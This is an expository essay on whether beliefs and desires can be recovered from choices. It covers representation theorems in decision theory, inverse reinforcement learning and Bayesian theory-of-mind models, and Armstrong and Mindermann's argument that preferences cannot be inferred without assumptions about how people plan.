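Her choices depend only on probability multiplied by utility, and the products are the same in both rows. Offering her other prizes doesn't help if everything is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the general recipe. Take any state s that has probability p(s) on the first interpretation, replace this by some other positive probability q(s), and multiply the utility of every outcome in that state by p(s)/q(s). Then

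q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u = p(s) × u

so the expected utility of every act stays the same. Savage's axioms still hold too, because Joan ranks the prizes in the same order in all weathers. We could even attribute the *same* probabilities to everyone who satisfies the axioms, however differently they bet.

This doesn't contradict Savage's theorem. The probabilities are unique among the representations in which each outcome is equally valuable in every state, but nothing in Joan's preferences between acts shows that her values meet that condition. Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a 1971 letter. A man thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation, but he would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, because money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who assumed that $100 was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he thought her survival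 more likely than not.

Baccelli also applies the point to Ramsey's approach. Ramsey's Almighty could ask Joan whether she would rather have the chocolates on a wet day or a dry one, and her answer would distinguish the two rows of the table. But she would then be choosing between kinds of weather, which no ordinary bet lets her do.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probability we infer from someone's choices is unique only relative to what we count as a constant outcome. Suppose a pound will be worth two dollars if the government wins an election and one dollar if it loses. Someone who cares only about how many pounds she ends up with is indifferent between a bet that pays £100 if the government wins and one that pays £100 if it loses. If we treat a pound as the constant prize, her probability for a win is 1/2. But $100 is worth £50 if the government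 wins and £100 if it loses, so she values a bet that pays $100 on a loss twice as much as one that pays $100 on a win. If we treat a dollar as the constant prize, her probability for a win is 1/3, even though her beliefs and preferences are the same.

We can learn more about an agent's desires from her choices than about her beliefs. Baccelli observes that rescaling the utilities state by state leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes within each state unchanged, along with the relative sizes of the differences between them. So we can learn that Joan prefers chocolates to honey by more than she prefers honey to nothing, without knowing what weather she expects. The exceptions are states to which she may give no probability. If Joan would pay nothing for any bet on rain, she may be certain that it will stay dry, or she may not care what she gets if it rains.

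However, we can't learn how much more she would enjoy the chocolates in one kind of weather than in the other, and anyone trying to please her may need to know. Suppose a friend has seen a forecast that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and can arrange for her to get chocolates either only if it rains or only if it stays dry. His choice makes no difference on the first interpretation, but he should choose rain on the second.

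An agent's choices may not fix even the ranking of her utility differences if her probabilities and utilities can vary with the act she is considering, as they might if she can influence the result but doing so takes effort. In one of Baccelli's examples, an act pays 49, 25 or 1 depending on the state, and the agent values it the same as a certain 25. She might value money in proportion to its amount and give the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Or her utility for this act might be the square root of the amount, with probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. The act is worth the same as a certain 25 under both interpretations, and we can make similar adjustments for every other act.

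### Jeffrey and Bolker

Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by making preferences hold between propositions, which are also the objects of belief. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways p could come true, p₁, p₂ and so on, weighted by how likely each one is if p is true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

For example, how much Joan wants it to rain depends on how good rain would be if she stayed in, how good it would be if she went to the beach, and how likely she would be to do each if it rained. An act is just a proposition that she can make true.

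Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in 1966. One of its conditions is that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" should never be better than both or worse than both. Another, called impartiality, in effect requires the agent to be consistent about which propositions she treats as equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

The agent no longer needs preferences about wet strolls in dry weather, but the result is less unique than Savage's. Suppose Joan has applied for a job. Here are two ways of representing her attitudes to what might happen:

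| What might happen | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| She hears nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| They turn her down | 0.4 | −2 | 0.2 | −4 |

The two representations give the same ranking of these propositions and every combination of them. For example, "She gets the job or hears nothing" has a desirability of 4/3 on the first and 1 on the second, and both values fall between those of getting the job and hearing nothing. But the representations differ in the beliefs and desires they assign her. On the first, she thinks rejection is twice as likely as success, and getting the job would be twice as good as rejection would be bad. On the second, she thinks success is twice as likely as rejection, and getting the job would be only half as good as rejection would be bad.

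Jeffrey's agent ranks chocolates in the rain against chocolates in dry weather, which rules out many of the alternatives that Baccelli's recipe produces, but the job example shows that some remain. Bolker's theorem deals with propositions that can be divided without limit, rather than just three possibilities, but the same kind of rescaling still works unless the agent's desirabilities are unbounded. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two different probability functions in that setting must disagree about which of some pair of propositions is more likely, so they never differ only in their exact numbers.

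### Slices of cake

One reply to the problem of the chocolates is that chocolates on a wet afternoon and chocolates on a dry one are different outcomes, and each can have its own utility. Savage's third axiom requires outcomes to be described this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day than a cold one, so the outcome has to be something like "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires every assignment of outcomes to states to count as an act, so there must be an act that gives Joan lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. The more detail we include in the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts she has to rank.

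It is also unclear how much the description of an option should include. The economist Amartya Sen described a person who likes cake but never takes the largest slice, because that would look greedy. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small slice. If the host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. Adding a slice he doesn't take reverses his apparent preference between the other two, so no ranking of the slices by themselves can account for both choices.

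There is nothing wrong with his preferences. He prefers a medium slice to a small one when a larger slice is available, but prefers the small slice when the medium one is the largest on the plate. His choices are consistent once we describe each outcome by both the size of the slice and whether it was the largest available.

The same method can deal with a conflict between people's choices and the sure-thing principle. In a version of Maurice Allais's problem, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, they prefer $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 to $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. The two options pay the same amount as each other on tickets 35 to 100 in both cases, so under the principle, changing that amount shouldn't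 reverse the preference. A defender of the principle can say that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing.

John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that if we are free to redescribe outcomes like this, we can make *any* choices consistent. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, staying at home to visiting Rome, and climbing mountains to staying at home. Although these preferences seem circular, Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing, so for him staying at home instead of climbing is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. But we could draw the same distinction for someone whose preferences were circular for no reason, and then the axiom against circular preferences would rule nothing out.

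Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice or greed might justify a preference, so Maurice and the cake-eater may be consistent. A slice's position on the plate normally doesn't justify one, so someone who chose in circles could not cite it to show that their choices were consistent.

This lets the axioms rule out some patterns of choice again, but we must first judge what is worth caring about before we can say whether a set of choices is consistent. We can't infer that judgement from the choices, because we need it to decide what the options were. We might instead count only the differences that the agent cares about. That seems a better way to describe an eccentric who minds which side of the plate his cake comes from, but it assumes that we already know part of what he wants.

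Redescribing the outcomes also makes it harder to observe preferences between them. Nobody can offer the cake-eater a choice between taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate and taking it when there is a larger one, because in any actual choice there either is a larger slice or there isn't.

### Using the theorems to interpret people

Bolker's theorem impressed Lewis and Davidson, who hoped that decision theory could help a radical interpreter get from physical facts to beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do this, because each one leaves the agent's beliefs undetermined, doesn't apply to ordinary agents, or depends on information that the interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

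The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem leaves beliefs undetermined. Suppose Joan thinks it more likely that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen than that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London. Some of the probability functions that fit her preferences reverse this ranking. Lewis's preference for natural properties does not help, because a function that reverses her ranking is no less natural than one that preserves it. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function, but only for agents who have preferences about impossible acts. If having beliefs and desires required such preferences, ordinary people would have neither.

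James Joyce proposed restoring uniqueness to Jeffrey's theory by adding facts about which of two propositions the agent is more confident in. A decision theorist can reasonably assume such facts, but an interpreter is supposed to discover them. Bradley instead adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Joan might rather learn that "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" than that "if there is beef, there will be beer". We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she prefers. To ask her, we would already need to know which word in her language means "if".

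Hattiangadi and Stefánsson concede that this doesn't prove a suitable theorem is impossible. They think one is unlikely because its axioms would have to be weak enough for everyone with beliefs and desires to satisfy, yet strong enough to determine what those beliefs and desires are. This is a strong case against deriving beliefs and desires from preferences alone, but it has less force against the fuller theory that Elliott attributes to Lewis, which also lets the interpreter use what typically causes a person's experiences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply to this kind of proposal that the interpreter must already know what the evidence is evidence of before applying a principle of charity about evidence. Whether causes can supply that knowledge is a question about perception, outside the scope of representation theorems.

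Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that the theorems start from preferences, which choices don't determine either. When Joan acts, we learn at most that she prefers none of the other available options to the one she chose. To find out how she ranks those other options, we would need to know what she would choose if the best ones were unavailable, and theorists usually assume that this choice would reveal her present preference.

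Elliott argues that what an agent would choose if she had only two options often doesn't reveal which of them she prefers now. This evening Joan could go out for Thai food or Italian food, but she could also dance around like a chicken or sing a power ballad. If the chicken dance and the ballad were her only options and she didn't know it, she would presumably still try to go out for dinner. If she did know it, she would have to believe that something very strange had happened to the world, and her choice in that state of mind might have little to do with how she ranks the two now. Elliott accepts that her choice would plausibly reveal her preference when we remove only a few options. We can learn whether she prefers Thai food to Italian food by closing the other restaurants, but a representation theorem needs a far larger set of preferences than that.

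Knowing how Joan would act if her evidence were different, as Lewis's interpreter does, is not enough either. Elliott illustrates this with three possible worlds that are alike in everything she will ever do or perceive. She might give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9, or probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. Their weighted average value is 7 in both cases. No experience would rule out one of the three worlds and leave another, and no act of hers would bring about one rather than another, so the two interpretations always predict the same behaviour. Lewis proposed to choose between such interpretations by limiting which beliefs and desires a person could reasonably have. Elliott thinks Lewis's approach is broadly right, but leaves open whether those limits would be enough.

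### What the theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that the probabilities and utilities in that description are the beliefs and desires that make her act. To conclude that, we also need a theory of what beliefs and desires are, such as the theory that having them is just having preferences that fit the description. Elliott thinks the theorems may still help us explain some mental states in terms of others, or understand how beliefs, values and preferences fit together in one mind.

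They are also useful for measurement when we already know something about the agent. Ramsey compared his method to using Newtonian mechanics in physics, which is useful even though we know it is false, and he thought psychologists were entitled to similar assumptions. If we have good reason to think that $100 is worth the same to someone whichever way a coin lands, her bets are good evidence of how likely she thinks heads is. We usually have such a reason when the coin is in a sealed box, but not when a man bets on his wife's operation.

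## Can an algorithm recover what people want without knowing what they believe?

A navigation service can suggest better routes if its designers know how drivers weigh speed against safety or scenery. Few drivers could put numbers on these preferences, but every trip gives some evidence of them. Value learning is the attempt to build systems that use people's behaviour to estimate what they want, and then act on the estimate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a case in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

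But a driver who takes the longer of two roads may enjoy the view, or may never have heard of the shorter one.

### From rewards to acts and back again

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for situations and acts. The algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that gets a high total score. This works well for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to write down a good score for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, labour economists do the same when they try to infer what workers value from their choices between job offers.

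The usual model of the agent has five parts:

- the situations she can be in, s
- the acts open to her in each, a
- her expectations, p(s′|s, a), the probability that act a in situation s leads to situation s′
- a discount factor, β, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step she has to wait
- the reward, r(s, a)

The value of an act is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead:

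Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is what she can expect to earn from s′ onwards. A perfect maximiser would always choose the act with the highest Q. Real people vary, so researchers usually assume that better acts are exponentially more likely:

probability of a in s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The sum in the second line runs over all the acts b available in s, and σ measures the noise. If σ is 1, an act worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an act worth two units more is about 7.4 times as likely. Economists usually interpret the noise as passing influences that the agent knows about and the observer doesn't, while machine learning researchers more often treat it as randomness built into the agent's policy, but the formula is the same under both interpretations.

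### Why the calculation does not run backwards

Rawat and Rust use this model to state the identification problem. The reward, the expectations and the discount factor together determine the policy. Learning what someone wants requires inferring the reward from the policy, and there is no unique way to do that without further assumptions.

Behaviour provides far too little evidence to determine all the unknowns in the model. Suppose an agent faces two situations, with two possible acts in each. Even unlimited observation would give us only two numbers, the probability of the first act in each situation. But the model has nine unknowns: four rewards, four probabilities for what the acts lead to, and a discount factor.

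Explaining a choice by discounting alone can mislead us. If Joan eats one chocolate now when she could have had two by waiting, she may care little about the future, or she may doubt that the second chocolate would arrive.

Even if we knew her expectations and her discount factor, the reward would still be ambiguous. Attach any number h(s) we like to each situation, and change every reward as follows:

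new reward = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

We have added the discounted expected number for the next situation and subtracted the number for the present one. Researchers call this reward shaping. Over a sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

−h(s₀) + βh(s₁) − βh(s₁) + β²h(s₂) − β²h(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except −h(s₀). Every plan that starts from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and the best plan is still the best.

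Suppose Joan is on the sofa and has a discount factor of 0.9. She can read, which ends the episode, or walk to the kitchen, where she can eat chocolate or an apple. Let h be 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else.

| Situation and act | Original reward | Original value | New reward | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa: read | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sofa: walk to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
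| Kitchen: eat chocolate | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen: eat apple | 4 | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −6 |

Walking beats reading by 4 under both reward functions, and chocolate beats the apple by 6. The noisy-choice formula depends only on these differences, so Joan would also make the same mistakes equally often. But under the first reward function she goes to the kitchen for the chocolate, while under the second she enjoys the walk and gets nothing from the chocolate. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, unlike in the previous section's example of chocolates in the rain, where a change in her probabilities hid a change in her utilities.

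An extreme case is to set the reward for each act equal to the logarithm of how often Joan does it. This always fits her behaviour perfectly. It amounts to saying that, in every situation, Joan wants to do whatever she usually does there.

The ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict what Joan will do in an unchanged house. But it matters if a robot has to decide whether to bring her chocolate, or if the house changes. Suppose she learns that the kitchen is locked. With the original rewards she would stay and read, but with the new ones she would still set off for the kitchen, because the walk itself is worth 9.

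Rawat and Rust report a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot. One method trained the robot to imitate expert behaviour using a reward signal that depended on how its body worked at the time. When researchers disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely. A robot trained with a second method, which tries to separate the reward from these shaping terms, developed a new crawling gait. The second method is guaranteed to separate them only when each action has just one possible result and rewards depend only on the situation, which is rarely true of people.

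### Assuming that people are right

The most common way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that people's expectations are accurate, which economists call rational expectations. We can then learn the probabilities by recording what happens after each act, without measuring anyone's beliefs. This removes four of the nine unknowns in the small example. Researchers often take the discount factor as known too, which removes one more.

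Two observed numbers still can't determine four rewards, so we also have to know the reward for one act in each situation. A study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, set the reward for giving up the story at zero. With such an anchor, we can infer from the observed choices how much better or worse each other act is, and then work back to all the rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit the behaviour perfectly.

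The assumption of accurate beliefs is reasonable for someone's daily drive to work, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose two market stalls charge the same price for cherries. The left stall sells imitations and the right stall sells real ones, but Joan thinks it is the other way round. She wants real cherries and cannot taste the difference, so she never finds out. On nine visits out of ten she goes to the left stall.

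With σ at 1, the noisy-choice formula implies that the left-hand stall is worth more to her by ln 9, or about 2.2. If we assume that she knows what each stall sells, we have to conclude that she prefers imitations to real cherries by 2.2, when she actually prefers real ones by the same amount. More visits would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error, and a shopping assistant that relied on it would buy her imitations.

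Some newer methods learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without estimating the probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still rely on the assumption, because they use what actually happened in place of what the person expected to happen.

### Tennis players with a known goal

The opposite approach is to take the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, did this with professional servers, who can aim to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that a server wants to win the service game, so his reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They then inferred how likely he thinks each kind of serve is to land in, and how likely he thinks he is to win the rally if it does.

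They first estimated the true probabilities from records of play and calculated the best strategy. By their estimate, Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71 to about 92 per cent if he changed where he aimed and Djokovic did not adapt. (Djokovic would adapt eventually, so the lasting gain would be smaller.)

They then asked what the servers would have to believe for their choices to make sense. Professionals vary the direction of their serves. A server who cares only about winning and thinks one direction is best should choose it every time, apart from a little noise. So the servers would have to believe that the three directions are about equally good, although the records show that they often aren't.

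The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead we assume the server plans. If Andy Murray is thinking about the whole service game, his choices against Djokovic imply beliefs on which he would win only 58 per cent of those games, when he actually won 72 per cent. If he is thinking only about the current point, the inferred beliefs imply the correct 72 per cent, though they are still wrong about which direction is best. Of the ten pairs of players that Anderson and colleagues studied most closely, the point-by-point model fitted best for four and the whole-game model for only one. They conclude that the servers' main problem is false beliefs rather than an inability to act well on their beliefs. This seems the best reading of the results if the players care only about winning, but Anderson and colleagues could not reach it from a known reward alone and also had to test several assumptions about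 planning.

In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) assumes that tennis players are perfect maximisers, and infers from their departures from the winning strategy that they want something besides winning. A cautious serve is more likely to start a rally, and Dupuy's model allows players to prefer winning a point through a rally to winning it with the serve alone. The estimates show this preference in 119 of 151 players, and it is statistically significant in 76. Without this preference, players would win about 2.4 percentage points more of their matches.

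Both studies could be right, because Dupuy considers how risky the serve is and the other study considers where it goes. But Dupuy explains lost points by what players want and the other study by what they believe, and each gets its answer by holding fixed what the other allows to vary. Dupuy offers some separate evidence that players love rallies. Top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on them, although roughly 45 per cent of the points a server wins come from unreturned serves. But players who underestimated the importance of the serve would train in the same way.

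### Inferring both from a walk to lunch

People seem to infer beliefs and desires together without much trouble. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a mathematical model of how people do this in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reported a larger test in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

In a typical scenario from the later study, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but he walks past it and round a building until he can see the other spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. He then goes back to the Korean truck. Most people conclude that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, and that he likes Mexican food best and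 Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appears.

The model reaches such conclusions by Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

It considers many combinations of initial beliefs and desires, all roughly equally likely at the start. For each combination, it calculates how likely the student is to take that path, assuming he slightly dislikes walking, updates his beliefs on what he sees, and chooses by the noisy formula. Combinations that make the path likely become more probable.

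Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a triangle moving around a simple map and asked them to rate its desires and initial beliefs. Across 73 scenarios, these were the correlations between each model's answers and the average human rating:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Walker always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
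| Simple cues from the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Assuming true beliefs made the judgements about both desires and beliefs worse. The simple cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to the human ratings. The cues did much worse than the full model on desires.

The permutation argument helps explain why the full model works. If we swap Lebanese and Mexican in everything the student believes and wants, he likes Lebanese food best and expects to find it round the corner, so he should be pleased to see the Lebanese truck there. To explain why he leaves, we would have to say that he mistakes it for the Mexican one. The model rules this out by assuming that people correctly see whatever is in their line of sight. That assumption didn't help in scenarios where the second spot was empty, because an empty spot would disappoint him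 whichever of the two cuisines he preferred. Neither the model nor the participants could then identify which truck he had been hoping for.

The high correlations here mean that the model agrees with people, not that either is right, since there was no fact about the triangle's favourite food. The setting also gave the model information that an algorithm watching real shoppers would lack, including a complete list of what the walker might want and an exact map of what he could see.

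### Ignorance, temptation and a closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents who can err both by holding false beliefs and by abandoning plans when a nearby temptation looks better than it did from a distance. An algorithm that treats every departure from the best plan as random noise may conclude that a person who smokes daily but wishes to quit values smoking more than quitting.

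In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop, instead of the direct route past a doughnut shop. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The model keeps both possibilities open and links her beliefs to her preferences. Her path is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but no evidence of this if she knew it was closed.

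Forty people wrote their own explanations of this path. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model and the participants ranked the same three explanations highest. In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop on two days and the café on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is not clearly a majority, but it counts against assuming that people most value whatever they choose most often.

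### Later models

Researchers had to specify by hand what the agents in these early models could believe and want. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has aimed to make such models easier to build and scale up. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes a model of the agent for a given question, uses it to infer the agent's state of mind, and adjusts the model as needed. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) applies the same kind of inference to longer sequences of behaviour and compares hypotheses about goals and beliefs again after each action.

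*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) presents a programming language for this kind of reasoning. In one program, Zoe hopes to run into Ali at a bar. Ali prefers good bars close to his office, but Zoe doesn't know where he works. If they meet, she learns something about where his office is and can use that to guess which bar he will choose the next day.

All this makes joint inference more practical, but it does not solve the identification problem. When two combinations of belief and desire make the behaviour equally likely, Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but the choice between them depends entirely on the probabilities the model started with. For example, Zoe can work out where Ali's office is only because what he looks for in a bar is already written into the program.

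A different approach is to estimate only what the behaviour can determine. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) observes that some quantities are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices, so we can estimate them without choosing an anchor. In the table of Joan's rewards, her preference for chocolate over an apple once she is in the kitchen is one of these quantities, but how much she would like someone to bring her the chocolate is not.

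### What else to observe

Watching the same person in different surroundings can remove much of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if we observe an agent in two environments where acts have sufficiently different consequences, we can recover the reward up to a constant. For example, locking the kitchen separates a Joan who wants chocolate from a Joan who wants the walk, but only if she knows about the lock. If someone locks it while she is asleep, she will set off for the kitchen in either case.

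Her reaction when she gets there would also be informative. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018), people tried to infer from an agent's emotional reactions what it had wanted and expected. They could identify its desires in every condition, including those where it had watched the outcome without causing it. A choice depends on belief and desire together, whereas disappointment and surprise can occur separately. If Joan is surprised but pleased to find imitations in her bag, she probably didn't mind which kind she got.

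We can also ask people what they are trying to do. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares where college players say they aim with where they actually aim and where they should aim. Such reports are most useful when they are about beliefs the observer can check. If Joan says the left-hand stall sells real cherries, we no longer have to guess why she goes there. If we then tell her it sells imitations, and she believes us and changes stalls, the nine visits in ten that seemed to show a taste for imitations become evidence that she wanted real cherries.

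## What if people also plan badly?

The methods of the last section allow for false beliefs, temptation and random slips, but otherwise treat people as competent at getting what they want. People fail to get what they want in far more ways than any model covers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an algorithm could learn about someone's preferences if it assumed nothing about how well they plan.

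### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their model of a person has two parts, a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, π, so p(R) = π. It includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and mistakes. To make the algorithm's task as easy as possible, they suppose that it already knows what the person would do in every situation and exactly how her environment works. It only has to work back from π to p and R.

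Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function we give it.
Then p(R) = π.

The smallest example is a single choice. Joan picks cake over salad, and at least three accounts of her fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What she picks |
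|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Cake |
| Takes cake regardless | 0 | 0 | Cake |

A friend bringing lunch for her should bring cake if the first account is right, salad if the second is, and either if the third is.

Watching Joan in new surroundings won't help. Locking the kitchen could show whether she wanted the chocolate or the walk only because we assumed that she would respond sensibly to the lock. Here the algorithm's input already includes what she would do if the kitchen were locked, and all three kinds of account are consistent with it.

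Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a system might serve someone if it had no further information. They measure this by regret, the difference between the reward she gets and the most she could have got. If a robot always serves Joan cake and the second account is right, she gets −1 instead of 1, so the regret is 2, the largest possible. The robot can hedge by tossing a coin, which makes the expected regret 1 whether she prefers cake or salad, but no way of serving her guarantees an expected regret below 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. Whatever a system does, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest possible. Without assumptions about the planner, the system can't rule that function out.

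### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but people can still draw a sensible one. So we might hope that the simplest combination of planner and reward function is the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a combination by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, which extend the rows of the cake table to everything a person does:

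- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs her policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that always takes the act with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else

These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour. The shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be extended with two instructions. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy, and the second turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. If these instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. This difference is relatively small, because the instructions are only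 a few lines long and a program that reproduces everything a person would do must be enormous.

Suppose we excluded the degenerate pairs and found the right account of Joan, with all her real biases in the planner and everything she cares about in the reward function. We could then put a minus sign in front of every reward and have the planner reverse all the signs first. The new pair would predict exactly the same behaviour, but according to it Joan hates everything she actually loves. The new pair is again within c bits of the old one.

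Two accounts within c bits of each other can still differ in probability, because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits would make the flipped account about a thousand times less likely. But it isn't obvious that the right account would be the shorter one, since "take the largest" is no shorter an instruction than "take the smallest". Observing more of her behaviour could not change the odds, because both accounts predict it perfectly.

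The length of a program also depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the right account of Joan is the single symbol 0 and every other account is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take at most c bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a reasonable language.

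Other measures of simplicity do no better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the planner that ignores rewards is still about as simple as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't help, because no reward function is simpler than one that gives 0 for everything. Nor does requiring only the planner to be simple, because "take the highest immediate reward" is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the two to be equally complex also fails, because we could then use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

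### How much of this is proved

The first theorem and the regret bound are mathematical results. So is the claim that the degenerate and flipped pairs are within c bits of their rivals, assuming the basic operations take at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the corresponding claim about reasonable languages in general as semi-formal. They only conjecture that the *right* account is much more complex than the degenerate ones.

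Their main argument for the conjecture is that the right account has to include a great deal of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right account has to treat this effect as a bias and give its size for each product, while not treating a willingness to pay more for nicer chocolate as a bias. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because on each of them Joan is either never mistaken or always as mistaken as possible.

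They add that judgements about rationality differ between cultures and between people, and that some people change their minds about the rational answer to Allais's problem after hearing an argument. An account of Joan's biases would therefore depend on who wrote it as well as on what she does. They also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

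This doesn't settle the matter, because a very complicated account can still be the shortest one available. The laws of physics, together with the initial state of the universe, are complicated, and they have a degenerate rival, the "law" that everything on a complete list of events happens. Physicists can ignore that rival because the list is much longer than the real laws. If Joan's brain contained something like a reward function and a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to describe her behaviour. If it works in some other way, the shortest description may contain nothing that corresponds to what she wants. The conjecture is plausible, but it depends on how brains work, which Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments don't establish. The flipped pair would be a problem even if the conjecture were false.

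### Where the missing assumption could come from

People tell mistakes from preferences all the time, and they mostly agree. If Joan puts salt in her tea and makes a face, nobody concludes that she likes salty tea. But the theorem applies to human observers as well as algorithms. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that people did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

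An algorithm could try to learn these assumptions by collecting people's judgements of one another's mistakes. But making a judgement is also behaviour, and any reward function can account for any set of judgements if it is paired with a suitable planner. The algorithm would therefore need the modest normative assumption that people are usually sincere and right when they call something a mistake.

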